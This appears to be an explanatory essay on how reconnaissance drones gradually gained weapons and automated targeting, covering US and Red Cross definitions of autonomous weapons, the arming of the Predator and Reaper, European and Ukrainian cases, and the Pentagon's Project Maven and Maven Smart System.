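# Creeping autonomy in armed drones: how surveillance aircraft move toward automatic attack

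## What does autonomy mean in an armed drone?

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. A person flies it by radio, software flies it, or the two share the work. A reconnaissance drone gathers information with cameras or other sensors and carries no weapons. An armed drone carries missiles or bombs, or is itself the weapon. The usual example of the latter is the loitering munition, which circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes.

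Many armed drones began as reconnaissance aircraft. Armed forces later added weapons, then software that picks out possible targets in the video, and in some cases the ability to finish an attack after the radio link fails. These additions may form a pattern called "creeping autonomy", in which targeting tasks pass from people to machines through a series of small upgrades, without anyone making a single decision to build an autonomous weapon.

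Whether armed forces are moving surveillance drones toward automatic attack depends a good deal on what "autonomous" means. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, says governments have no agreed definition in international talks. This section first describes what happens in an attack, then turns to the definitions.

### The steps of an attack

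The kill chain is the military name for the steps between first sighting and explosion. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) splits it into three steps: identify, track and engage. The targeting sequence divides it more finely, into seven: find, identify, track, select, approve, strike and assess.

Suppose a crew on the ground carries out every step of an attack, using a drone's camera to watch a road. Someone watches the video until a vehicle appears (find). They work out whether it is a tank, a farm truck or an ambulance (identify), and keep the camera on it as it moves (track). They choose that vehicle, out of everything in view, as the one to attack (select). Someone with the authority gives permission (approve). The crew fires the weapon (strike), then checks whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it (assess).

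In practice several people share these jobs. In Ukraine, a strike by one first-person-view drone typically takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A pilot steers the small aircraft through its onboard camera, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

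Software can take over most of this work one piece at a time. A detection program can flag anything that moves and leave the rest to the crew. Automatic target recognition also labels the objects by comparing patterns in the sensor data with stored examples. A tracker keeps the camera on a vehicle. A ranking program puts one vehicle at the top of a list, which is a fair part of selecting it. Last-stage guidance steers the weapon into a target that a person has chosen, even if the radio link fails. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, had this kind of guidance. Operators piloted the weapon for most of the flight and had to give up control only for the final dive.

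Approval differs from the other steps because no program gives permission in the sense that a commander does. An armed force can, however, give permission earlier, at launch, for any target of a certain kind that the weapon comes across. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes roughly this arrangement for the loitering weapons that can attack unaided. People fix in advance how long the weapon may stay up, where it may go and what category of target it may hit. A person still makes the decision, but before there is any particular vehicle to look at.

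### Autonomy belongs to functions

If each step can be given to software or left to a person, then whether a whole drone is autonomous is not a very good question. Boulanin and Verbruggen call talk of autonomy as a general attribute of systems "imprecise, if not meaningless." They define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. A drone performs many tasks, so under this definition it can be autonomous in some and not in others.

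Autonomy also requires very little intelligence. An autonomous function needs a sensor, a way to decide and a way to act, but the decision method can be crude. The same study gives a landmine as an example of the simplest kind of control, because it detonates if the weight on it falls within a certain range. A modern recognition program is far more complicated, but it is not autonomous in any deeper sense than the mine is.

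Some governments have defined autonomy by sophistication. British military doctrine of 2017, which Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, reserved the word for a system "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action from several. Under so demanding a definition, a force could automate finding, identifying, tracking, selecting and striking, one after another, and still report truthfully that it owns no autonomous weapons. The functional approach is more useful for tracking a gradual process because it shows each transfer of a task from human to machine as it happens.

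The most important distinction is between autonomy in flight and autonomy in targeting. Autonomy in flight means taking off, holding a course, navigating without satellites and landing. Autonomy in targeting means carrying out the steps of the targeting sequence. A reconnaissance drone that takes off, flies its route and returns with nobody at the controls has a great deal of autonomy in flight but cannot attack anyone. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that automatic navigation may raise no significant ethical, legal or strategic risk, while automatic targeting raises greater concern.

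Automating a drone's flight is different from automating its attack, but the two overlap. Most drones need a continuous radio link for everything from steering to firing, and jamming, hills or distance can cut it. CSIS calls this link the tether. Removing the need for it is as much a reason to automate the attack as to automate the flying. Last-stage guidance does both, because steering toward a point the pilot has marked is a flying task and also the strike.

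The software that automates an attack need not be on the aircraft. CSIS separates autonomy aboard the drone from autonomy in the command software that merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and tracks who is flying what. If a program at headquarters chose the targets and sent out the coordinates, the drone would only navigate, but the attack could still be fully automatic. CSIS wants the legal definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such programs. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, drones in Ukraine often already split the work between a cheap onboard computer, which makes the split-second judgment about whether something is a target, and remote computers, which handle the rest.

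### Three classes of weapon

The best-known definitions come from the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks a rapid revision could pose to American and allied personnel. The definitions below are from the 2023 version.

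Once switched on, an *autonomous weapon* can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." In military English, "engage" means "attack."

An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. It is still classed as autonomous even though a person is watching it.

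A *semi-autonomous weapon* attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator." Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as the example.

People who argue about these weapons mostly use a different set of terms, based on the "loop," the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. The Congressional Research Service matches the two sets. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the human is "in the loop" because the weapon doesn't attack until a person has picked the target. With an operator-supervised weapon, the human is "on the loop" because the attack goes ahead unless the person stops it. "Out of the loop" means that the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to intervene.

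American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service states that the policy prohibits neither developing nor using autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which may mean judgment about when and where to launch. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that existing policy obliged a human to authorize each engagement at some point, and calls the colonel "simply wrong."

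A weapon can automate most of the targeting sequence and still count as semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense allows software in this class to acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot, and home in on the target in the final approach, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

The operator's choice of target can also be indirect. Semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile homes in on something within the area its seeker covers, on the ground or in the sky. It counts as semi-autonomous because the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in that area when the seeker switches on.

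An operator may also select a "specific target group" and leave the weapon to deal with its members, provided that the group is a particular one, such as one formation of tanks. Just Security infers from examples like this that a broad category like "any armored vehicle" would probably be too wide. The glossary firmly excludes a general class of targets, or even a single model of tank. The article raises a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear from the directive whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. On one reading, the weapon has changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight, with no change to its software.

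The glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. The first definition depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what it is meant to do, so a single weapon can arguably meet both. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril seem to be an example. According to Just Security, the drone can run an entire mission by itself and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. If its users follow that rule, the Altius is semi-autonomous because of design choice and standing orders, and new orders, perhaps with a change of settings, could make it autonomous.

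### The Red Cross definition

In 2015, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon as any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions," meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention (quoted in Boulanin and Verbruggen). Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets, and attacking includes intercepting, damaging and destroying them.

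The American and Red Cross definitions overlap in many respects. Under both, a drone that finds, identifies and tracks a vehicle by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person must approve the attack. They differ on how much of the target selection the software has done. The American glossary defines selection as settling on a target for attack, so the operator makes the selection by approving it. The Red Cross wording includes searching and identifying in selection, so the software has done much of the selecting before the operator acts. The disputed standard of "meaningful human control," which many states and the Red Cross would apply, raises the question of whether that final approval is enough.

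The Red Cross wording also defines autonomy by what the weapon can do, with no clause about intention. On a plain reading, a drone that could complete an attack alone would count as autonomous even if its owners always kept an operator in charge of firing.

### Three claims to test

With these terms in hand, the creeping autonomy thesis comes down to three claims, which later sections test against the record:

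1. Upgrades come in small steps. Each one moves a single function, or part of one, from a person to software and leaves the rest of the sequence alone.
2. Each step is easy to justify by itself, for instance as an answer to jamming or to overworked crews, without anyone having to argue for an autonomous weapon.
3. No rule or institution has to decide on the whole.

Any of these claims could turn out to be false. The claim about small steps would fail if armed forces mostly acquired automatic attack by ordering new weapons designed for it. That has happened at least once, with Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The thesis therefore has to show that small steps are a common way to arrive at an autonomous weapon, though not the only one. The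 claim about justification would fail if commanders, lawyers or engineers regularly refused such upgrades, or accepted them only after a dispute about autonomy itself.

The claim about rules is the most open to challenge, because an American policy directive requires senior officials, with some exceptions, to approve an autonomous weapon even when it is a modification of an older weapon that was not autonomous. Yet the directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, however autonomous, and weapons that stay semi-autonomous do not need this special approval. A reconnaissance drone could therefore be upgraded to carry out most of the targeting sequence before anyone had to seek that approval. The provision would then work only if someone noticed that the last upgrade, which removes the operator's choice of target, was different enough from the earlier ones to need approval.

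## How did drones built for reconnaissance come to carry weapons?

The Predator is the best-documented case of a reconnaissance drone that became a weapon. This slow, propeller-driven American aircraft first flew in 1994 and carried only cameras for its first years. The US Air Force then added a laser to guide other aircraft's bombs, and later armed the drone with missiles. Several countries have since bought unarmed drones and armed them, and fighters in Iraq and Ukraine have turned consumer camera drones into bombers.

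### Why the first Predators carried no weapons

The idea of arming drones is older than the Predator. In December 1971 an Air Force squadron in California fired a guided missile from a converted target drone, the first such launch from a remotely piloted aircraft, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. None of these drones entered service. In *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021) blame ungainly launch and recovery equipment and arms control. The 1979 SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union treated the last version of the drone as a cruise missile, so each one would have counted against the American quota.

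The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,300 miles. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift and delivers a weapon. An armed drone fits that description fairly well. Congress then limited the Pentagon's joint drone office to "nonlethal" aircraft.

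The law helped keep the Predator unarmed. The Air Force may have drifted toward arming it, but the manufacturer, General Atomics, had the possibility in mind from the beginning. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011), a history based on interviews with the people involved, reports that the company's president, Thomas Cassidy, expected to arm the aircraft at some point, and that its wings already had attachment points that could take very light munitions.

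In the mid-1990s, the Air Force wanted an aircraft that could take pictures. It was retiring its last reconnaissance jets, and its chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, feared a gap that satellites could not fill. The main obstacle to adopting the Predator drone was indifference. Fogleman said the Army wanted it without being "passionate about it," and the Air Force had hardly looked at it. He set up a squadron in July 1995, the year the Predator began flying over the Balkans, and lobbied for control of the program. Congress settled the question of control by returning drone programs to the armed services, and the Air Force took full charge of the Predator in 1998.

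Big Safari, a small Air Force office exempt from most of the usual procurement reviews, became responsible for developing the aircraft. It aimed to quickly deliver what its staff called "the 80 percent solution."

### The laser

During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, drones could find targets that pilots then had trouble hitting. Most allied aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian missiles, and cloud often hid the ground from them. A Predator drone could fly lower and find a tank, but the pilots overhead could not see its video. Controllers in Italy had to guide them to the tank by describing hills and buildings over the radio.

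On April 14 the Air Force gave Big Safari three weeks to fit drones with a laser designator, which marks a target with laser light so that a guided bomb from another aircraft can home in on it. The modified drones left for the Balkans 38 days later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth*. On June 2 an operator followed a Serbian military vehicle into a garage or barn and marked the building with the laser, and an American A-10 attack jet bombed it. Serbia accepted peace terms the next day, which Whittle calls a coincidence.

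Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that operated the Predators, had refused to take responsibility for the laser-equipped ones. After the war it removed the lasers and put the ordinary cameras back, because the laser was not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser while commanding US air forces in Europe, was furious when he took over Air Combat Command in early 2000 and discovered this. The laser came back because he wanted it. Its removal shows that small upgrades do not necessarily accumulate, since routine administrative decisions can undo them.

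On May 1, 2000, Jumper's headquarters announced that the Predator would now find and mark targets, and that arming drones was "the next logical step." A congressman, Curt Weldon, had used the same words in 1996 to describe a $10 million trial of guided weapons with drones. The Pentagon opposed that plan and Congress dropped it. By 2000 the Air Force had flown a laser-equipped Predator over Kosovo, and arming drones seemed a smaller change.

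### The missile

In June 2000 Jumper chose the Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile that homes in on a laser spot. The missile was light, the Army had thousands of them, and Big Safari estimated that fitting it would cost about $485,000, a small sum for the Pentagon.

The missile would let the crew strike a target that might be gone before another weapon arrived. That September, unarmed Predators over Afghanistan twice filmed a man whom analysts believed to be Osama bin Laden. Submarines were supposed to attack with cruise missiles, but none was in position the second time. Jumper's project to arm the Predator originally had nothing to do with the hunt for bin Laden, according to Air & Space Magazine, whose account comes from a later book by Whittle. The hunt made the existing project more urgent and greatly strengthened the argument for it.

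Lawyers interrupted the work twice. In August 2000 they forbade any hands-on changes until congressional leaders had approved a new program, which delayed the engineers by ten days. The second delay, over the INF Treaty, was longer. The engineers could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft until a Pentagon committee ruled on whether an armed Predator was a banned cruise missile, so they took the wings off, laid them on sawhorses and tested the connections there. In December the committee decided that the armed Predator was not a cruise missile under the treaty. The committee could have stopped the project, but its job was only to interpret the treaty's definition, not to decide whether the United States should have armed drones.

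A Predator first launched a missile in flight, an inert one, on February 16, 2001, and a live one five days later. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA, the Pentagon and the White House argued that summer over who would pay if a $3 million aircraft crashed and who would give the order to fire. The CIA's director, George Tenet, doubted that his agency should operate such a weapon outside the military chain of command. When two senior colleagues said they would happily pull the trigger, he told them that neither they nor he had the authority. On August 1 a committee of deputies concluded that killing bin Laden with a Predator would be lawful self-defense. They left the other questions to their superiors, who discussed them on September 4 but did not settle who should fire.

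The 9/11 Commission judged that these debates "had little impact in advancing or delaying" the armed Predator, because officers and engineers were handling the work. The episode strongly supports the creeping autonomy thesis, because the weapon was nearing readiness while the people responsible for its use were still arguing about who would control it.

The September 11 attacks ended the argument, and three days later a team was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators. On October 7, a crew in the CIA's parking lot in Virginia fired a missile from a Predator in combat for the first time. The crew had followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, to a compound. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, apparently Omar's bodyguards.

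People found the compound, chose the target, gave permission and fired, so none of these changes automated a targeting decision. But they did put more of the targeting sequence on a single aircraft. The original Predator could help its crew find, identify and track a target. The laser added part of the strike, and the Hellfire added the rest. Any targeting software the Air Force installed later would run on an aircraft that could also fire.

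### The Reaper

The Predator could carry only two Hellfires. General Atomics had meanwhile built a larger version, the Reaper, which flew nearly three times as fast and carried more than 15 times the weapons load. The U.S. Air Force announced the name in 2006 in *'Reaper' moniker given to MQ-9 unmanned aerial vehicle*, which quoted the service's chief of staff, Michael Moseley, on the move from reconnaissance to "a true hunter-killer role." Moseley thought the main advantage was persistence, ahead of pilot safety, since a fully loaded Reaper could stay airborne for up to 14 hours.

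The Reaper began flying surveillance and ground-support missions in Afghanistan on September 25, 2007, according to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper UAV now flying in Afghanistan*. A dispute like the one in 2000 and 2001 does not seem to have delayed it. The Pentagon's lawyers had already ruled on the treaty, and the armed Predator had been in combat for six years.

### Unarmed drones that guide other weapons

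A drone can play a large part in an attack without carrying a weapon. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study from Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, describes several ways. In "buddy lasing," the method tried in Kosovo, the drone's crew marks the target and another aircraft releases the bomb. One Air Force tally lists more than 1,660 cases of Predators and Reapers doing this for other aircraft between January 2010 and February 2017. Drones also find targets and pass on the coordinates, or watch where artillery shells land so that the gunners can correct their aim.

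Drones have spotted targets for artillery since at least the 1991 Gulf War, when US Navy drones directed the guns of two battleships. Iraqi soldiers learned that a drone overhead meant shells were coming. In eastern Ukraine, according to a US Army handbook that Holland Michel cites, Russian forces needed only 10 to 15 minutes to direct accurate artillery fire at a target after a small drone spotted it. In August 2014 such a drone appeared over a Ukrainian convoy, and the shelling that followed destroyed more than 200 vehicles. The attack made little news abroad, although the major news agencies all covered an American drone strike that month in which at most four missiles were fired at a house in Pakistan, killing five people.

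During Turkey's four-month offensive in Afrin, in northern Syria, in 2018, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone appears to have contributed to more deaths by finding targets for other weapons than by firing its own. Turkey's state news agency counted 680 people killed by other weapons in strikes on targets that TB2s had found, and 449 killed by the TB2s' own weapons. These figures deserve some caution, because a government at war has reasons to shape them.

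Responsibility can also be hard to assign when one force watches and another fires. In December 2011 an unarmed American Predator detected a group crossing a mountain pass from Iraq into Turkey, and analysts thought they might be Kurdish fighters. The United States passed the information to Turkey, whose aircraft bombed the group and killed 34 civilians.

Arming a reconnaissance drone is a smaller change than it looks, because its crew may already be finding targets and guiding bombs dropped by other aircraft. Adding a missile mostly saves the wait for another aircraft, which makes the upgrade easy to justify. It also follows that a drone can take part in lethal strikes while unarmed.

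### Buying unarmed, arming later

France also moved from unarmed to armed drones, but more slowly than the United States. It ordered its first Reapers in 2013, without weapons, and was flying them over the Sahel by January 2014. Holland Michel lists nine French operations between March 2018 and April 2019 in which an unarmed Reaper supported a deadly attack. In one, the Reaper's crew coordinated all the aircraft and soldiers involved. The defense minister, Florence Parly, had announced in September 2017 that France would arm its drones, arguing that a crew that could watch for hours should also be able to strike at the best moment. Holland Michel dates the arming of the Reapers to January 2020, although the French government reported a first armed strike in Mali in December 2019.

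The Netherlands signed for four unarmed Reapers in 2018. It later ordered four more, along with missiles and bombs.

Turkey began operating the TB2 as a surveillance aircraft in 2014 and test-fired missiles from it at the end of 2015. Russia assembled an Israeli reconnaissance drone under license as the Forpost, then developed an armed version. The Russian defense ministry showed the armed version striking targets in Ukraine in March 2022. Barrie and colleagues suspect that success with drones and artillery in eastern Ukraine helped persuade Moscow that it needed armed drones as well. If they are right, the use of unarmed drones contributed to demand for armed ones, much as it had in Kosovo.

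India fits the pattern less neatly. Its armed forces have long discussed arming their Israeli Heron surveillance drones under Project Cheetah. In 2020 the navy leased two American SeaGuardians, relatives of the Reaper, for surveillance. In October 2024 India ordered 31 drones of the same family in a deal that included 170 Hellfire missiles. This was a new purchase of armed aircraft, which ministers had to approve, rather than an upgrade to drones India already had.

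A buyer may also need the seller's permission to arm its drones. The United States government approved weapons for Italy's Reapers in November 2015, several years after Italy began flying them. Holland Michel's study still pictured an unarmed Italian Reaper in 2020.

### The German argument

Germany publicly debated whether to arm its drones for longer than most countries did. The dispute began at a parliamentary hearing in 2014, where only the Greens and the Left party opposed the government's plans, according to *Heron TP in Israel* (2022). In 2018 parliament approved the lease of the Heron TP, a large Israeli drone that can carry missiles, but without the missiles. The governing parties had agreed that parliament would decide on weapons separately, after a legal and ethical review.

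In a report to parliament, the defense ministry argued that armed drones would protect German soldiers and their partners and could also help to protect civilians (BMVg, 2020). Late that year the Social Democrats, the junior partner in the coalition, refused to support the plan. Their co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that only a very thin line separated defending soldiers from killing by joystick. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) describes the plan as "put on ice", and it remained on hold until after the next election.

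On April 6, 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the budget committee approved the purchase of 140 missiles. Sixty were for training and 80 for possible combat, and a draft resolution allowed combat use only with parliament's explicit approval, according to Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones*. The armed forces said the missiles were for "improving the protection of soldiers on deployments abroad" (quoted in Jennings, 2022). The chair of the defense committee, Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, told reporters that a drone gathers intelligence but a commander must also be ready to defend the troops, so "it's essential to put weapons on the drone" (Ghana News Agency, *German lawmakers clear way for purchase of armed drones*). The Christian Democrats, now in opposition, welcomed the missiles but not the conditions. Frei (2022), in *Verteidigungspolitische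 Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*, called the conditions a declaration of mistrust in the armed forces.

Germany's Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats agreed to allow armed drones in their coalition deal of November 2021, three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the war cannot fully explain the change.

Some opponents also feared that a piloted drone with missiles would be a step toward one that attacked by itself. German governments replied by treating the two as separate questions. The 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and called for a worldwide ban. The 2021 agreement permitted armed drones but again rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control.

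The reply describes the Heron TP correctly, since adding a missile does not take the decision to fire away from the crew. But the opponents were worried about what would come next, and a ban on weapons completely outside human control, like the demanding British definition of 2017, does not cover most of the intermediate steps. Still, the German decision does not confirm the opponents' prediction. It was close to the opposite of creeping, because parliament knew what it was deciding, took eight years over it and attached conditions.

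### Quadcopters from the shop

A quadcopter is a small drone with four rotors, often sold to consumers for filming. Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, used quadcopters to film and scout, and reportedly to help direct car bombs. By the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, it was also dropping small explosives from them. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US special operations, said in 2017 that the group had for a time had tactical superiority in the airspace below American jets.

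In Ukraine the change came later and on a far larger scale. Barrie and colleagues, writing just before the full-scale invasion, found only very limited use of crude armed drones there, though small reconnaissance drones were already useful to the artillery. Infantry units short of shells had an obvious reason to want drones that could also hit the targets they found. After February 2022 both armies used commercial quadcopters to drop grenades on trenches and vehicles. They then began using large numbers of first-person-view drones that crash into the target, some of which can now finish the attack without a pilot.

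The best-known objection came from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market. In April 2022 it suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine, saying it did not want its products used in combat. Both sides kept getting its drones through volunteers and resellers.

The armed Predator needed money from the Air Force, approval from congressional leaders and a favorable treaty ruling, and the lack of any one of these could have stopped it. A soldier could arm a quadcopter without any of them, which makes the quadcopter the strongest case here for the claim that drones can become armed without an institution deciding to arm them.

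### Drones that never received weapons

Many reconnaissance drones have stayed unarmed. The Global Hawk, a large American jet-powered drone that has been flying since 1998, carries cameras, radar and equipment for intercepting signals, and the Air Force has never made it a strike aircraft. It flies at around 60,000 feet and looks far to the side, so its crew seldom ends up watching a single truck and wanting a missile to fire at it, as a Predator crew might. The US border agency flies an unarmed version of the Reaper. The Air Force has also kept some Reapers unarmed so that they can carry Gorgon Stare, a camera system that films an area the size of a city.

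Of the 360 Predators built, the usual count lists 285 as reconnaissance models and only 75 as armed ones. But in March 2009 the Air Force alone was operating 195 Predators under the armed designation. The count probably records how the aircraft left the factory, and many of the 285 must have received weapons, or at least the armed designation, later.

Holland Michel reports that in 2020, 12 of the 95 countries with military drones definitely operated armed ones, not counting loitering munitions, and that another 22 were acquiring or developing them or had used them before. Even armed drones spend most of their time on surveillance. Before 2014, American Predators and Reapers released fewer than four weapons per hundred missions. From 2014 to 2016, during the war against Islamic State, they released about 17.

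So only some reconnaissance drones come to carry weapons. Most of those that did could carry a small munition, worked close enough to their targets to use it, and served forces that kept seeing targets they could not hit in time. An unarmed drone can still take part in an automatic attack. In April 2018 the American manufacturer AeroVironment demonstrated a Puma, an unarmed, hand-launched surveillance drone, automatically passing the position of a moving boat to a Switchblade loitering munition.

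## How did the interpretation of drone video become automated?

For years, human analysts watched and interpreted the video that drones recorded. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a program to find objects in drone video automatically. Its best-known product, a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 and had helped American forces strike thousands of targets in Iran.

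### More video than analysts could watch

The US Air Force received 4,806 hours of drone video in 2001, according to The Verge's *US Air Force looks to ESPN for tips on analyzing drone footage* (2012). Smithsonian Magazine reported that the Air Force's intelligence network was later archiving about 402,000 hours a year, along with 2.5 million still images. That is roughly eighty times as much video, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

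Watching 402,000 hours of video once would take about 200 full-time workers a year, but interpreting it takes far more people. General James Cartwright, then the second most senior officer in the US military, said he needed 19 analysts for the video from a single Predator, according to The Washington Times (2010). He expected one aircraft with next-generation sensors, which could follow scores of targets at once, to need 2,000 analysts.

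The shortage affected some video more than others. *The UAV Data Firehose* (2010) describes young analysts in Virginia who watched every second of certain live feeds from Iraq and Afghanistan and warned troops about roadside bombs. They rarely went back to the archive, which might have shown patterns of insurgent activity over months. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that drones elsewhere sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The work also wore people out. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the Air Force cut shifts from 14 hours to 10 and, for a few months, brought in a therapy dog.

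Satellites added even more images to review. The technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Hiring more analysts could not keep up with that volume, which also gave the Pentagon a reason to automate that was unrelated to weapons. Analysts needed help regardless of how their findings were later used.

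### Project Maven

The idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer who had tried to track al-Qaeda in Afghanistan with Excel tables and PowerPoint diagrams. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, a colleague of Cukor's paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain kind of object appeared. This persuaded the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, to approve Project Maven in April 2017. He wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

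The team met the deadline, but the software worked poorly. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that in the first trials, at a base in Somalia, the algorithms judged every frame of video separately, so a marker flickered on and off as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The algorithms also flagged practically everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them.

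Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to sit with the analysts and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a hollow box or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, the software picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen, and some skeptics changed their minds. Manson says the technology was still "extremely shonky" for years afterward.

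Manson concludes that Maven was intended for targeting from early on, although officials said publicly that it had nothing to do with targeting. Work told her that he saw AI as the pursuit of autonomy, which he divided into "autonomy at rest," meaning software that finds targets and pairs them with weapons, and "autonomy on the move," meaning machines that cross the front line ahead of people. This fits poorly with the version of the creeping autonomy thesis in which nobody has a goal in mind, because Work had one. But the project he approved was a modest program for labeling video, and he could start it without persuading anyone to accept that goal.

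### From labels on a video to the Maven Smart System

Early users saw Maven's labels inside the programs they already used to watch drone video. Cukor wanted a single digital map on which an operator could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack it. He expected Google to build this "Google Earth for war," as Manson calls it in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). In 2018 Google employees discovered the company's part in Maven and protested, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Palantir, a data analysis company, built the map instead.

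The protest was the clearest refusal anyone made in this process, but it only changed the contractor and did not stop the work. Kraus reports that Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended the maintenance.

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether the Maven Smart System could help directly with targeting. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest," a phrase chosen to avoid the word "target." The corps passed on 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

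The system now combines drone video with many other sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. CSIS says it had 179 data sources for the Middle East command in 2024 and that the number has grown since. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, also lists location data from phones and social media posts. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems.

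Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly in 2026. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. Every regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licenses from October 1, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

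The system also gained large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, answer an analyst's questions and suggest courses of action, but they don't find tanks in video. According to Manson in GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS says the first day's figure was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but Manson says the number need not be due to AI. Her caution seems right, because an air force can prepare a long list of fixed targets before a war, and the published totals don't separate those from targets the software helped to find during the fighting.

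### From detection to suggested target

Suppose a drone is filming a truck on a road. Software can produce five kinds of output about the truck, each building on the one before.

A *detection* marks a patch of the image as containing an object, usually with a confidence score. Someone has to set the minimum score for a detection to appear on the screen. Lowering it reduces missed targets but increases false alerts.

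A *class* is one of the labels, such as "truck," that the software learned in training. The software may give an unfamiliar vehicle the label of whatever class it most resembles.

A *track* links the detections from frame to frame, so that the software identifies a moving truck as the same truck throughout. This stops the flickering that annoyed the analysts in Somalia, and it records where the truck has been. If two trucks pass under a bridge together, the software may swap their histories.

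A *ranking* places the truck above or below other objects, according to criteria people have chosen. Finally, a *suggested target* presents the truck to someone for approval, with coordinates and possibly a weapon to use.

At the ranking stage, the truck becomes part of a recommendation to attack, because a list ordered by military value only makes sense if someone intends to attack what is at the top. The earlier detections, classes and tracks describe what is on the road, and a rescue team could use the same output to find flood victims.

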